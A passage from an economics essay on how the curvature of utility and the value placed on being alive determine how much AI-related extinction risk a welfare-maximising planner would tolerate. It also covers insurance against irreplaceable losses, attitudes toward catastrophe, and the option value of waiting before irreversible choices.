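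The same formula, applied to one person's death, implies that someone with logarithmic utility should never cross a road to collect a cheque, however large, if there is any chance of being run over. Yet people cross roads and take dangerous jobs for extra pay, even though they care whether they die. The formula fails here because it treats death as an extreme case of poverty.

### Adding a value for being alive

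Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, avoids this mistake by giving death a utility of zero and adding a constant, ū, to the utility of everyone who is alive:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + ln c if γ = 1

If γ is above 1, the second term is negative at every level of consumption, so without the constant everyone would be better off dead. With the constant, u is zero at some low level of consumption, called the zero point, where being alive is worth no more than being dead.

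Jones chooses ū to match what people pay to avoid a risk of death. American estimates value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, which means that people would give up about $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. That is $250,000 for each year of life, or about six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000. This ratio is the value of a year of life:

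v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c))

Dividing by marginal utility converts utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of consumption. If today's consumption is 1, then v is 6 whether γ is 1 and ū is 6, γ is 2 and ū is 7, or γ is 3 and ū is 6.5.

In Jones's first model, a planner who wants to maximise total welfare decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow at rate g and carries an extinction probability of about δ. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume c₀e^(gT) forever. The planner maximises e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)), which is the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of surviving.

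One more year of AI puts everyone's life at a risk of δ, a cost of δ·v(c) in units of annual consumption. It also raises consumption by the fraction g. The planner should continue while g is the larger of the two and stop when they are equal:

v(c) = g / δ

Jones tries growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, a figure he describes as made up for illustration. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so the planner runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10.

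| γ | Consumption when the planner stops (today = 1) | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold to raise v by 4. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction during that growth. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, so a 57% rise in consumption raises v by the same amount.

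γ only determines when the planner stops, although the table makes it look decisive. The planner starts only if today's v is below g/δ, a comparison that does not involve γ. If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is less than today's v of 6, so the planner never turns the AI on at any of the three values of γ. If v were 4 today, the planner would turn it on at all three.

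People with different incomes would also disagree about whether to start. At γ = 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average and 13 for someone who consumes twice that average. The first would want to start if the extinction risk were below 4% a year, and the second only if it were below about 0.8%.

### A single gamble on faster growth

In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The planner discounts future welfare at 1% a year plus the death rate, or 2% in total if the death rate stays the same.

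| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, even infinite consumption raises the tolerated extinction risks only slightly. Utility can never exceed ū, which is 7, and an average American already has 6, so no amount of money can increase the value of a year of life by more than a sixth.

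The gain from longer life has no such ceiling. A person who lives twice as long gets twice as many years at a utility of 6 or more, and in Jones's phrase these gains are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Moving from γ = 2 to γ = 3 cuts the tolerated risk by more than half if AI brings only growth, but barely changes it if AI also halves the death rate.

A planner who cares more about the future may even tolerate more risk. Jones finds that if consumption becomes infinite and the death rate halves, lowering the discount rate before mortality from 1% to −0.45% raises the tolerated risk at γ = 2 from 30% to 91%. If the death rate doesn't fall, the same change lowers the tolerated risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many would disagree.

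### Why choices about money cannot settle the matter

In both models, we have to estimate ū from evidence about risks of death, because we can't infer it from choices about money. Suppose we add a constant, k, to utility only in outcomes where people are alive. This doesn't change γ. It also doesn't change choices between money gambles, because everyone survives in every outcome, so each option gains the same k. Choices between options with an equal chance of death don't change either, because each option gains k multiplied by the same chance of survival.

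Now suppose a technology raises the utility of the living from u₀ to u₁ but has a probability p of killing everyone. With the constant added, the planner is indifferent if (1 − p)(u₁ + k) = u₀ + k. Solving for p gives

p* = (u₁ − u₀) / (u₁ + k)

The numerator is the gain from the technology, and k cancels out of it. The denominator is the value of the life the planner puts at risk, and it rises with k. If k makes present life barely worth living, so that u₀ + k is zero, the tolerated risk is 100%. As k increases, the tolerated risk falls towards zero. Knowing every choice a person would make between money gambles therefore doesn't rule out any tolerated extinction risk above zero.

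We can see the size of the effect in Jones's second model, with γ at 2 and total discounting at 2%. If today's consumption is 1, then ū is v + 1, and a future in which consumption grows at rate g is worth

U(g) = (v + 1)/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

for each person alive today. The planner compares U(0.02) with (1 − p)·U(0.10), and the tolerated risk simplifies to

p* = 1 / (3v + 2.5)

| Value of a year of life, v | Zero point, as a share of today's consumption | Tolerated extinction risk |
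|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 11.8% |
| 6 | 1/7 | 4.9% |
| 47,000 | 1/47,001 | 0.0007% |

Planners with these three values of v would all consider David Friedman's risky job worth $33,300 and buy the same insurance, but the first would tolerate more than 16,000 times as much extinction risk as the third.

The constant can also offset a difference in γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the tolerated risk in this model is 4/(v + 5), so a planner with a v of 77 would tolerate the same 4.9% risk as a planner with a γ of 2 and a v of 6.

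Financial economists have long been able to ignore the constant. The standard theory of portfolio choice with uncertain survival goes back to Menahem Yaari in 1965. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm, who study annuities, note that it usually doesn't require people to be better off alive than dead. This doesn't matter if investors cannot change their chance of survival, but an economist who uses the same utility function for extinction has to choose a value for the constant.

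### Subsistence as the zero point

The choice of zero point explains most of the large gap between Jones's results and those of Growiec and Prettner (2026) in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI-driven growth. At γ = 2 and 10% growth, their planner tolerates less than 0.001% at every discount rate they try, while Jones's tolerates 4.9%. Their discount rates and 1.75% growth without AI differ somewhat from his assumptions, but not by enough to explain a gap this large.

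Growiec and Prettner use the function u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), which is zero when c is 1, and they interpret a consumption of 1 as bare subsistence. The tolerated risk then depends on the ratio of today's consumption to subsistence. Working backwards from the results in their tables at γ = 1, 1.5 and 2 gives a ratio of about 47,000 each time. If average consumption is $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year, which nobody could live on. They may have entered annual consumption in dollars and left the subsistence level at 1.

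For CRRA utility with a constant, the zero point z, the value of a year of life and γ satisfy

(c/z)^(γ−1) = 1 + (γ − 1)·v

or ln(c/z) = v if γ = 1. Any two of the three determine the third. Jones fixes v at 6 and lets the zero point move as γ changes. Growiec and Prettner fix the zero point and let v move.

| γ | v, if today's consumption is 47,000 times the zero point | Zero point as a share of today's consumption, if v is 6 |
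|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 1/403 |
| 1.5 | 432 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 47,000 | 1/7 |

So when Growiec and Prettner raise γ from 1 to 2, they also make a year of life more than 4,000 times as valuable. At a consumption of $40,000 and a v of 47,000, one year of one person's life is worth almost $1.9 billion, compared with the $250,000 that Jones takes from American estimates. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same utility function as Growiec and Prettner but chooses its scale so that a year of life is worth four years of consumption. With its γ of 1.5, today's consumption is then about nine times the zero point.

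Growiec and Prettner's preferred case has a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year. Their table gives the tolerated risk as a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%. One sentence beside the table misprints this as 0.0028%, but their later discussion gives the correct figure. If we instead choose the constant so that v is 6 and change nothing else, the tolerated risk is about 16%. Their conclusion that a planner would avoid the technology unless it is almost completely safe therefore depends heavily on the zero point.

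Their case for spending money on safety is much more robust. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discounting, they find the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With a v of 6, the figure would still be about 80%.

### What the value of life implies about γ

*Risk-Aversion Sets Life Value*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, claims that differences in the value of life relative to income come mostly from differences in risk aversion, which seems to contradict the argument about the constant. The claim would be right if everyone had the same zero point and we knew where it was, since γ would then determine v. But choices between money gambles reveal nothing about the zero point, so they can't show that this is so.

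Economists can also infer γ from the value of life. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides on a later paper by Jones, Lashkari (2023) looks at how the value of life changes as people get richer. (The date on the slides must be wrong, since Jones's paper is from 2025.) In these models, a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of life by γ + 1/v per cent. The studies Lashkari cites put the actual increase between 0.5% and 1%. If v is 6, γ is between about 0.3 and 0.8, well below the 2 or 3 at which Jones's planner is cautious.

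Taken at face value, this evidence on γ would overturn the cautious results. At a γ of 0.8 or less, endless growth of 10% has infinite value in Jones's second model, so the planner would accept any extinction risk short of certainty. Few people would act on that result, and it depends as much on the assumption of unbounded utility as on the evidence on γ.

Setting γ to 2 also gives implausible results at low incomes. Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries. For someone who consumes a fiftieth of the American average, his function at γ = 2 gives a v of about −0.86, which absurdly implies that the person would be better off dead. With logarithmic utility, v would be about 2.1. A constant that fits American data at one level of income may fit very badly at another.

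### Separating risk from time

Growiec and Prettner point out another weakness of CRRA utility: γ also governs how people spread consumption over time. Someone with a high γ dislikes a rich year followed by a poor one, even when both are certain. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another for a better return, and under CRRA it is always 1/γ. Growiec and Prettner see no obvious reason why a person's wish for a steady income should match humanity's caution about extinction, and they ask readers to treat their results with caution.

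One suggestion is to use preferences developed by Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil, which separate risk aversion (γ) from the desire to smooth consumption over time. These preferences first use γ to replace an uncertain future with its certainty equivalent, then combine that with present consumption using a different parameter for smoothing.

In *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, Cordoba and Ripoll (2017) apply these preferences to health and longevity and argue that the preferences are flexible enough to fit the evidence on what people pay to avoid death. In an earlier version, they set both γ and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution below one. CRRA utility does not allow this because under it their product is always one.

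The reason for keeping γ below one is easiest to see in the simplest form of these preferences, where death is worth zero and there is no added constant. A future that people will live to see with probability 1 − p then has a certainty equivalent of

(1 − p)^(1/(1−γ))

times its value if survival were certain. At γ = 0.5, a 10% chance of death reduces the value of the future by 19%. At γ = 1 or more, any chance of death makes the future worthless, as it did when we treated extinction as zero consumption.

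In this version, γ does determine how bad death is. A small immediate risk of death is as bad as losing 1/(1−γ) times that percentage of consumption for life, so matching a v of 6 requires a γ of about 0.83. But that γ comes from what people pay to avoid dying. Using a γ of 2 taken from choices about salaries or shares would again mean rejecting every risk of death, however large the gain.

These preferences also fall outside the earlier proof, which assumed expected utility. O'Dea and co-authors (2020) built a model of lifetime saving with recursive preferences, which include Epstein and Zin's, and fitted it to estimates of the value of life. In this model, people who are more averse to risk save less and buy fewer annuities. They make an early death less of a loss by spending more while young and leaving money to heirs. Studies that implicitly treat being alive as worse than being dead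 get contrasting results. So under some theories, financial choices may depend on the value of being alive, and economists might be able to learn about that value by studying them. But they would need to look at choices that depend on how long people expect to live, such as whether to buy an annuity, and not just at ordinary gambles.

### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the value of a life directly from the figures that American agencies use. It is again $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. Jones assumes that society will develop AI anyway and asks how much it should pay to make extinction less likely. The risk of extinction is 1%, and it arrives once, after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter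 of it.

With these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, even if it cares only about people who are alive now. Counting one future generation of the same size raises this to 29.5%. Jones compares these figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

The best level of spending depends strongly on the value of life. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if a life is worth $5 million and rises to 20.2% if a life is worth $15 million. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

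Jones keeps γ at 2 throughout. Solving his equation with other values, while holding the value of life at $10 million, gives safety spending of about 18% of GDP at γ = 1 and 14% at γ = 3. A higher γ slightly reduces spending on safety because people feel each further cut in consumption more sharply, while the benefit of surviving stays the same. A high γ in this model is therefore not a sign of great caution about extinction.

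### What the bend does decide

Curvature still matters because it limits how much the gains from a technology can be worth. In Jones's second model, infinite consumption therefore justifies a 93.4% risk of extinction when γ is close to 1 but only 7.1% when γ is 2. Curvature also determines how people's tolerance for risk changes as they get richer. At γ = 2, doubling today's consumption raises v from 6 to 13, and the risk people would accept for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.4%.

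Trammell and Aschenbrenner follow this effect over centuries. In their model, better technology allows higher consumption but also raises the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. A planner can give up some consumption at any time to reduce the risk. Early on, people are so poor that the planner gives up nothing, and the risk rises. Later, another dollar of consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner does more and more to reduce the risk.

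Once the planner has started paying for safety, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · V

C is consumption, δ is the yearly risk, V is the value of civilisation's future, and β measures how sharply the risk falls when the planner limits consumption. The left side is the benefit of a small percentage increase in consumption, and the right side is the harm from the extra risk. If γ is above 1, V levels off because utility has a ceiling, while C^(1−γ) shrinks as consumption grows. The yearly risk must therefore shrink too, fast enough that the total risk over all future time stays finite. At γ = 1 the risk falls too slowly for the total to stay finite, and below 1 it never approaches zero, so in both cases catastrophe is eventually certain.

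The zero point affects this process by changing V. If life is more valuable, the planner accepts less risk each year at any level of wealth, but in the long run the risk falls at the same rate. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, γ is 1.5, technology advances by 2% a year and the risk of catastrophe is now about 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years and then declines, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If γ were 1 or less, that chance would be zero, however valuable a year of life is today.

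## Losses that money cannot make good

The constant Jones adds for being alive is a simple case of state-dependent utility, in which a person has a separate utility curve for each state of the world. Kenneth Arrow applied the idea to insurance in the 1970s. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, applied it to irreplaceable things, such as family snapshots, good health or a child's life.

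Let K(w) be a person's utility at wealth w if they still have something money cannot replace, and L(w) their utility at the same wealth if they have lost it. For a risk of death, the thing lost is the person's own life, and w in L(w) is the money left to heirs. The gap K(w) − L(w) measures how bad the loss is. The slopes K′(w) and L′(w) are the value of another dollar in each state. γ describes only how quickly the slope changes along one of the curves.

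### Why people leave some losses uninsured

Insurance moves money from one state to the other. Suppose the loss has probability p and the insurer charges a fair price, so that premiums just cover the expected payout. For every dollar the owner gives up if the thing is safe, the insurer pays (1 − p)/p dollars if it is lost. The effect of that exchange on expected utility is

(1 − p) · [L′ − K′]

The owner therefore buys more cover as long as an extra dollar is worth more after the loss than without it, and stops when the slopes of the two curves are equal. The distance between the curves doesn't affect how much cover the owner buys.

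If the owner can replace a thing for $10,000, losing it is the same as losing $10,000, and a risk-averse owner insures it for exactly that sum. Bernoulli's merchant was in this position because his cargo had a market price. But suppose someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility would find losing an irreplaceable thing as bad as losing nine tenths of their wealth. Their utility is K(w) = ln w with the thing and L(w) = ln(w/10) without it. The curves are 2.3 apart at every level of wealth, but both have a slope of 1/w, so this owner buys no insurance, even at a fair price. The same owner would pay up to $90,000 to get the thing back, and would want $900,000 in compensation for losing it.

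Other curves can lead the owner to bet on keeping the thing. If K(w) is twice L(w) and both are logarithmic, the owner arranges to have twice as much money if the thing is safe as if it is lost. Cook and Graham point out that a household would insure each member for that person's financial contribution plus the cost of a funeral. The demand for insurance on a dependent child is therefore negative, however much the parents would give to save the child.

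Bets of this kind are hard to interpret. A sports fan who bets on the home team may think it will win, or may have more use for money if it wins and there is a week of celebration. Edi Karni, who developed much of the theory of state-dependent preferences, compared two people's risk aversion only if they would divide their money between the states in the same way.

### The price of a lower risk

A safety measure changes p itself. Expected utility is (1 − p)·K(w) + p·L(w), so reducing p raises it in proportion to the gap between the curves. Each dollar spent on the measure lowers it by the expected marginal utility of money. Dividing the first effect by the second gives what a person will pay per unit of risk:

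[K(w) − L(w)] / [(1 − p)·K′(w) + p·L′(w)]

When the loss is death, economists call this the value of a statistical life. For the owner with $100,000, it is about $230,000, so the owner would pay about $2,300 to reduce the chance of loss by one percentage point, but nothing for insurance.

If money is worthless in the bad state, as it would be for a dying person who doesn't care about leaving a bequest, then L is flat and L′ is zero. The person buys no life insurance at any value of γ, and would do better with an annuity, which pays only the living. Willingness to pay for safety can still be very large, because it depends on how far L lies below K. It also rises with the risk of death that the person already faces, because they are less likely to live to spend the money. At a 50% risk, it is about twice what it is at a negligible risk.

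Extinction is an extreme case because nobody would be left to collect on a policy or pay a claim. Cook and Graham note that fair insurance needs a large group of insurers whose total wealth is the same whatever happens. An economist who measured concern about extinction by how much insurance people buy against it would get zero for everyone, including people who would give up half their income to prevent it.

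The difference also matters for legal damages. Cook and Graham show that for most irreplaceable things, preventing the loss is worth more to the owner than the amount of insurance they would buy, but less than full compensation. Damages equal to the insurance would therefore give firms too little reason to prevent accidents, and full compensation would give them too much.

### Whether aversion to money risk raises that price

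Economists often assert that more risk-averse people will pay more to reduce their risk of death. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, found this puzzling. If "risk averse" means disliking the risk of death, the claim is true by definition. In the technical sense, risk aversion is a dislike of spread in outcomes, and the two outcomes of a mortality risk are fixed. The formula for willingness to pay includes the heights and slopes of the utility curves but not their curvature, which is what reflects risk aversion.

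But bending a curve usually changes its height or slope somewhere, so the answer depends on what we hold fixed. In their main comparison, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt assume that someone with no wealth is indifferent between living and dying, and they hold constant the sum of money whose loss would be as bad as death. Under these conditions, the effect of greater risk aversion depends on how much the person values a bequest.

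| Worth of another dollar left to heirs | Value of a very small cut in risk | Payment to remove the risk entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rises | Rises |
| The same for every dollar | Rises if the risk is low, falls if death is nearly certain | Rises |
| Less for each further dollar | May rise or fall | May rise or fall |

For a sizeable cut that still leaves some risk, the effect can go either way in all three cases.

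The first row is the clearest case for the common assertion. With CRRA utility and γ below 1, a person with $100,000 and almost no risk of death has a value of statistical life of $100,000 at γ = 0, $200,000 at γ = 0.5 and $1 million at γ = 0.9. But the calculation gives these values only because it treats death as equivalent to having no money, the assumption that led to absurd results about extinction.

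Without the two assumptions, the effect can disappear. If K bends more sharply but keeps the same height and slope at the person's current wealth, the value of a very small cut in risk doesn't change. The person will pay less to remove the risk entirely, because each dollar they give up makes the next one harder to give up. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt suggest that comparisons of this kind may be more useful, since economists can measure γ and the value of a statistical life but can hardly test what life is worth at zero wealth.

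Their analysis also undermines the common inference that workers who accept little extra pay for a risk of death are less averse to financial risk than other people. Suppose two workers are both risk neutral about money, but one places no value on leaving a bequest and the other values a dollar left to heirs half as much as a dollar spent while alive. When the risk of death is low, the second worker will accept half as much extra pay for the same danger.

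### A hundred separate risks or one shared risk

In a catastrophe, it may also matter how many people die together. Suppose 100 people face either separate 1% chances of death or a single 1% chance that all of them die at once. In both cases, each person's risk is 1% and the expected number of deaths is one.

| | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody dies | 36.6% | 99% |
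| Chance that exactly one person dies | 37.0% | 0 |
| Chance that two or more die | 26.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 die | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same expected number. The opposite preference is catastrophe acceptance. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral between the two distributions because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life.

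In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for spreading risk fairly. The case of two people is enough to show why. Suppose they face independent risks p₁ and p₂, and a planner can shift risk from one to the other without changing the total. If D(n) is how bad n deaths are, and D(0) is zero, the expected badness is

(p₁ + p₂)·D(1) + p₁p₂·[D(2) − 2D(1)]

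When the planner shifts the risk, only the product p₁p₂ changes, and it is largest when the two risks are equal. With risks of 5% and 15%, for example, the chance that both people die is 0.75%. With risks of 10% each, it is 1%, and the chance that neither dies also rises, from 80.75% to 81%. A planner who always prefers to equalise the risks must therefore think that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one, which means the planner is risk-seeking over the number of deaths.

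The proof assumes that the planner cares only about how many people die. Someone who values fairness for its own sake could choose equal risks and still think two deaths are more than twice as bad as one, but the function D cannot represent that person's preferences. Rheinberger and Treich also point out that Keeney assumed independent risks. Fairness gives no reason to prefer either of the two dangers to the 100 people, because everyone's risk is 1% in both.

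### Whether deaths together are worse

In 1968, Thomas Schelling gave the example of a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that nobody dies and a one-in-four chance that all four die, leaving nobody to grieve. Schelling thought they should fly together. The American President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately so that one of them will survive to govern.

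Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues for giving extra weight to very large losses. In an example that Rheinberger and Treich quote, he compares the certain death of 200 people with a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million die. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would deal with the second danger first. He thinks losing about two thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. This is plausible, since a country that lost so many people might also lose its hospitals, food supply and government.

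An extra weight of this kind can lead a planner to violate the Pareto principle, which requires respecting a unanimous preference. If the shared 1% risk came with a small payment to each of the 100 people, and they cared only about their own prospects, all of them would choose it, but a catastrophe-averse planner might overrule them. One reply is that people also care about what happens to their families and their country, which their own 1% risk leaves out.

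### What people choose

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from survey studies that ask people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In one study, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident or in separate accidents. Sixty-seven percent thought the separate accidents would be worse, and 20% thought the single accident would.

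Such answers may have little to do with the number of deaths. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving all of it to the northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 chose equal doses. That choice counts as catastrophe acceptance because it raises the variance of the number of deaths, but only from 8.75 to 9. People's views about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so the result is much better evidence of a concern for fairness than of catastrophe acceptance. In Rheinberger's own study of road safety, people held planners responsible for repeated small accidents but thought of rare large ones as bad luck.

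Wording also affects the answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the options by the number of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they described the same options by the number of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

The exceptions mostly involve unusual hazards or people with official duties. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion in a study of nuclear accidents, and Hubert and colleagues found it among 22 senior French administrators responsible for local safety. Regulators have often assumed that the public is catastrophe averse. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Some European countries limit how often accidents of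 a given size may happen. If such a limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, accidents that kill at least 100 people may happen only one ten-thousandth as often as accidents that kill at least one.

Most of the surveys involve fewer than 1,000 deaths and all are hypothetical, so extending their results to extinction would be a mistake. In his road-safety study, Rheinberger used scenarios with one to six deaths a year and estimated that the badness of n deaths rises as n^0.84. On that curve, killing eight billion people at once would be only as bad as about 208 million separate deaths.

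Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, used real money instead. They gave 91 participants in Rome, mostly students, €20 each and a 5% chance of losing it, then asked what they would pay to remove the risk. The average was €2.21 if each person faced a separate draw and €1.92 if one draw decided the outcome for everyone. Participants could buy protection only for themselves, so the 29-cent difference suggests that a loss seems slightly less bad when others suffer it too. The experiment doesn't measure what people would pay to protect a group.

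The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have an evolutionary argument for the opposite attitude. Suppose each member of a population leaves either one or three descendants, with equal odds. If each member's draw is separate, luck averages out and a large population doubles every generation. If everyone shares one draw, the population triples in about half of all generations and stays the same in the others, so its long-run growth factor is only √3, or about 1.73, per generation. After 20 generations, the first population has typically grown about a million-fold and the second about 59,000-fold. Natural selection should therefore favour creatures that are more averse to shared risks than to separate risks of the same size.

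The effect is strongest when the shared risk is death. If each person separately faces a 1% risk of death in each generation, births can make up for the losses, but a population that repeatedly faces a 1% chance of losing everyone will eventually die out. The argument is about risks to survival and reproduction, so a small bet in a laboratory is a weak test of it. It also explains only why people might have such an attitude, not whether they should.

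### Extinction and recovery

Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, as in Schelling's family example. It would also leave nobody to carry on, which is the outcome the President and Vice President fly separately to avoid. In Jones's model, the death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, because each gives an individual a 10% chance of dying. Jones suggests that a planner who distinguished the two might tolerate less extinction risk.

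In his second model, counting future generations doesn't make a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because the birth rate is fixed. After the certain loss, every later generation is a tenth smaller, which is the same expected loss as a 10% chance of having no later generations. Real populations, however, can recover. Suppose the world's population would otherwise stay constant for 1,000 years, and that survivors would make up a 10% loss evenly over 50 years. The world then loses 2.5 years of life per person in today's population from the certain deaths, compared with an expected loss of 100 years per person from the 10% chance of extinction. The chance of extinction is therefore 40 times as bad, even without any curvature in u or any special dislike of deaths that happen together. This ratio depends on counting the lives of people not yet born,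 which some ethical views reject, and on how long humanity would otherwise last. With 100 years left instead of 1,000, the ratio would be 4.

Estimates based on the value of a statistical life usually leave out future generations. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, but his total covers only the people alive at the time.

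Most people also seem to focus on those who would die. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and British students. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They then asked participants who thought extinction was the worst outcome whether the first and second outcomes differed more in badness than the second and third. In one British group, only about 23% thought the difference between the second and third was greater.

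About twice as many people chose that step when the question was about zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. More people also chose it when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and most chose it when told that survivors would go on to build a much better world. These changes suggest that the original answers reflected attention to immediate deaths more than a settled view that humanity's future has little value.

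## Irreversibility as a reason for caution without risk aversion

Extinction is much worse than the death of a tenth of humanity partly because survivors could recover from the latter. But the permanence of a loss is separate from its size. Felling a 300-year-old oak to widen a driveway is a small loss that can't be undone. A banking crisis that halved a country's income for five years would be a catastrophe, but income could later return to its old level. In the 1970s, economists showed that permanence alone can justify caution, even for someone whose utility curve is a straight line.

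### The value of waiting

Suppose an irreversible action has a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 1,000. A risk-neutral person considers only the average outcome. Acting now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which is better than doing nothing.

Now suppose the person can wait one period and then learn which outcome the action would have. A gain one period away is worth 0.95 of the same gain today. The person acts after good news and does nothing after bad news. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 100, or about 90, twice as much as acting now.

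An observer who didn't know the person could wait might mistake this for risk aversion. If the choice were now or never, the person would accept up to a 9.1% chance of the loss. Because they can wait, they will act now only if that chance is below 0.5%. Waiting can be better even if the news is not very reliable. If the news revealed the danger in only one bad case out of ten, and never gave a false alarm, waiting would still be worth 47.5. But the case for waiting depends on irreversibility. If the person could undo a bad result, for a total loss of 50, acting now would be worth 92.5 and there would be no reason to wait.

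Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the argument in 1974, as did Claude Henry. In their setting, a planner decides whether to develop a piece of wild land or preserve it for now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. Let B₀ be next period's benefit if the land is still wild, and B₁ the benefit if someone has developed it. Both are uncertain today. The option value, meaning the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known, is

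E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

In the first term, the planner learns the benefits and then picks the better use of the land. In the second, the planner has to choose based on average benefits. The difference is never negative, because a planner who receives information can always ignore it. In the example above, the difference is 90.25 − 42.75, or 47.5, where 42.75 is the value of acting one period later without learning anything.

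Arrow and Fisher called this "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity, which does depend on risk aversion. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar theory for firms. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a call option (the right to buy a share at a set price), and it gives up that option when it builds.

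Fisher argues that the two theories are formally equivalent, but they give slightly different figures here because someone with nothing to learn would act at once. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the value of waiting minus the value of the best choice available without learning, or 90.25 − 45 = 45.25. The 2.25 difference between the two figures is the value lost by delaying one period.

### When a bent curve weakens the case for early action

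In the land example, today's choice matters later only because it limits what the planner can do. Pollution emitted today also does harm later. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether the prospect of better science justifies more prevention now, as precautionary principles in environmental treaties suggest. They found that this depends on the shape of the utility curve.

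In their model, society consumes c₁ of a possibly toxic good now and c₂ later. Its welfare is

u(c₁) + E[v(c₂ − x·(d·c₁ + c₂))]

Here x is the unknown damage per unit, d is the share of early consumption that is still toxic later, and v is utility in the second period. Society gets some information about x before choosing c₂. Prevention means choosing a lower c₁.

The result depends on prudence, a measure that the economist Miles Kimball introduced in 1990. A prudent person saves more when their future income becomes riskier. For this, marginal utility must fall more and more slowly as consumption rises, which makes the third derivative of v positive. Absolute prudence is

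P(c) = −v‴(c) / v″(c)

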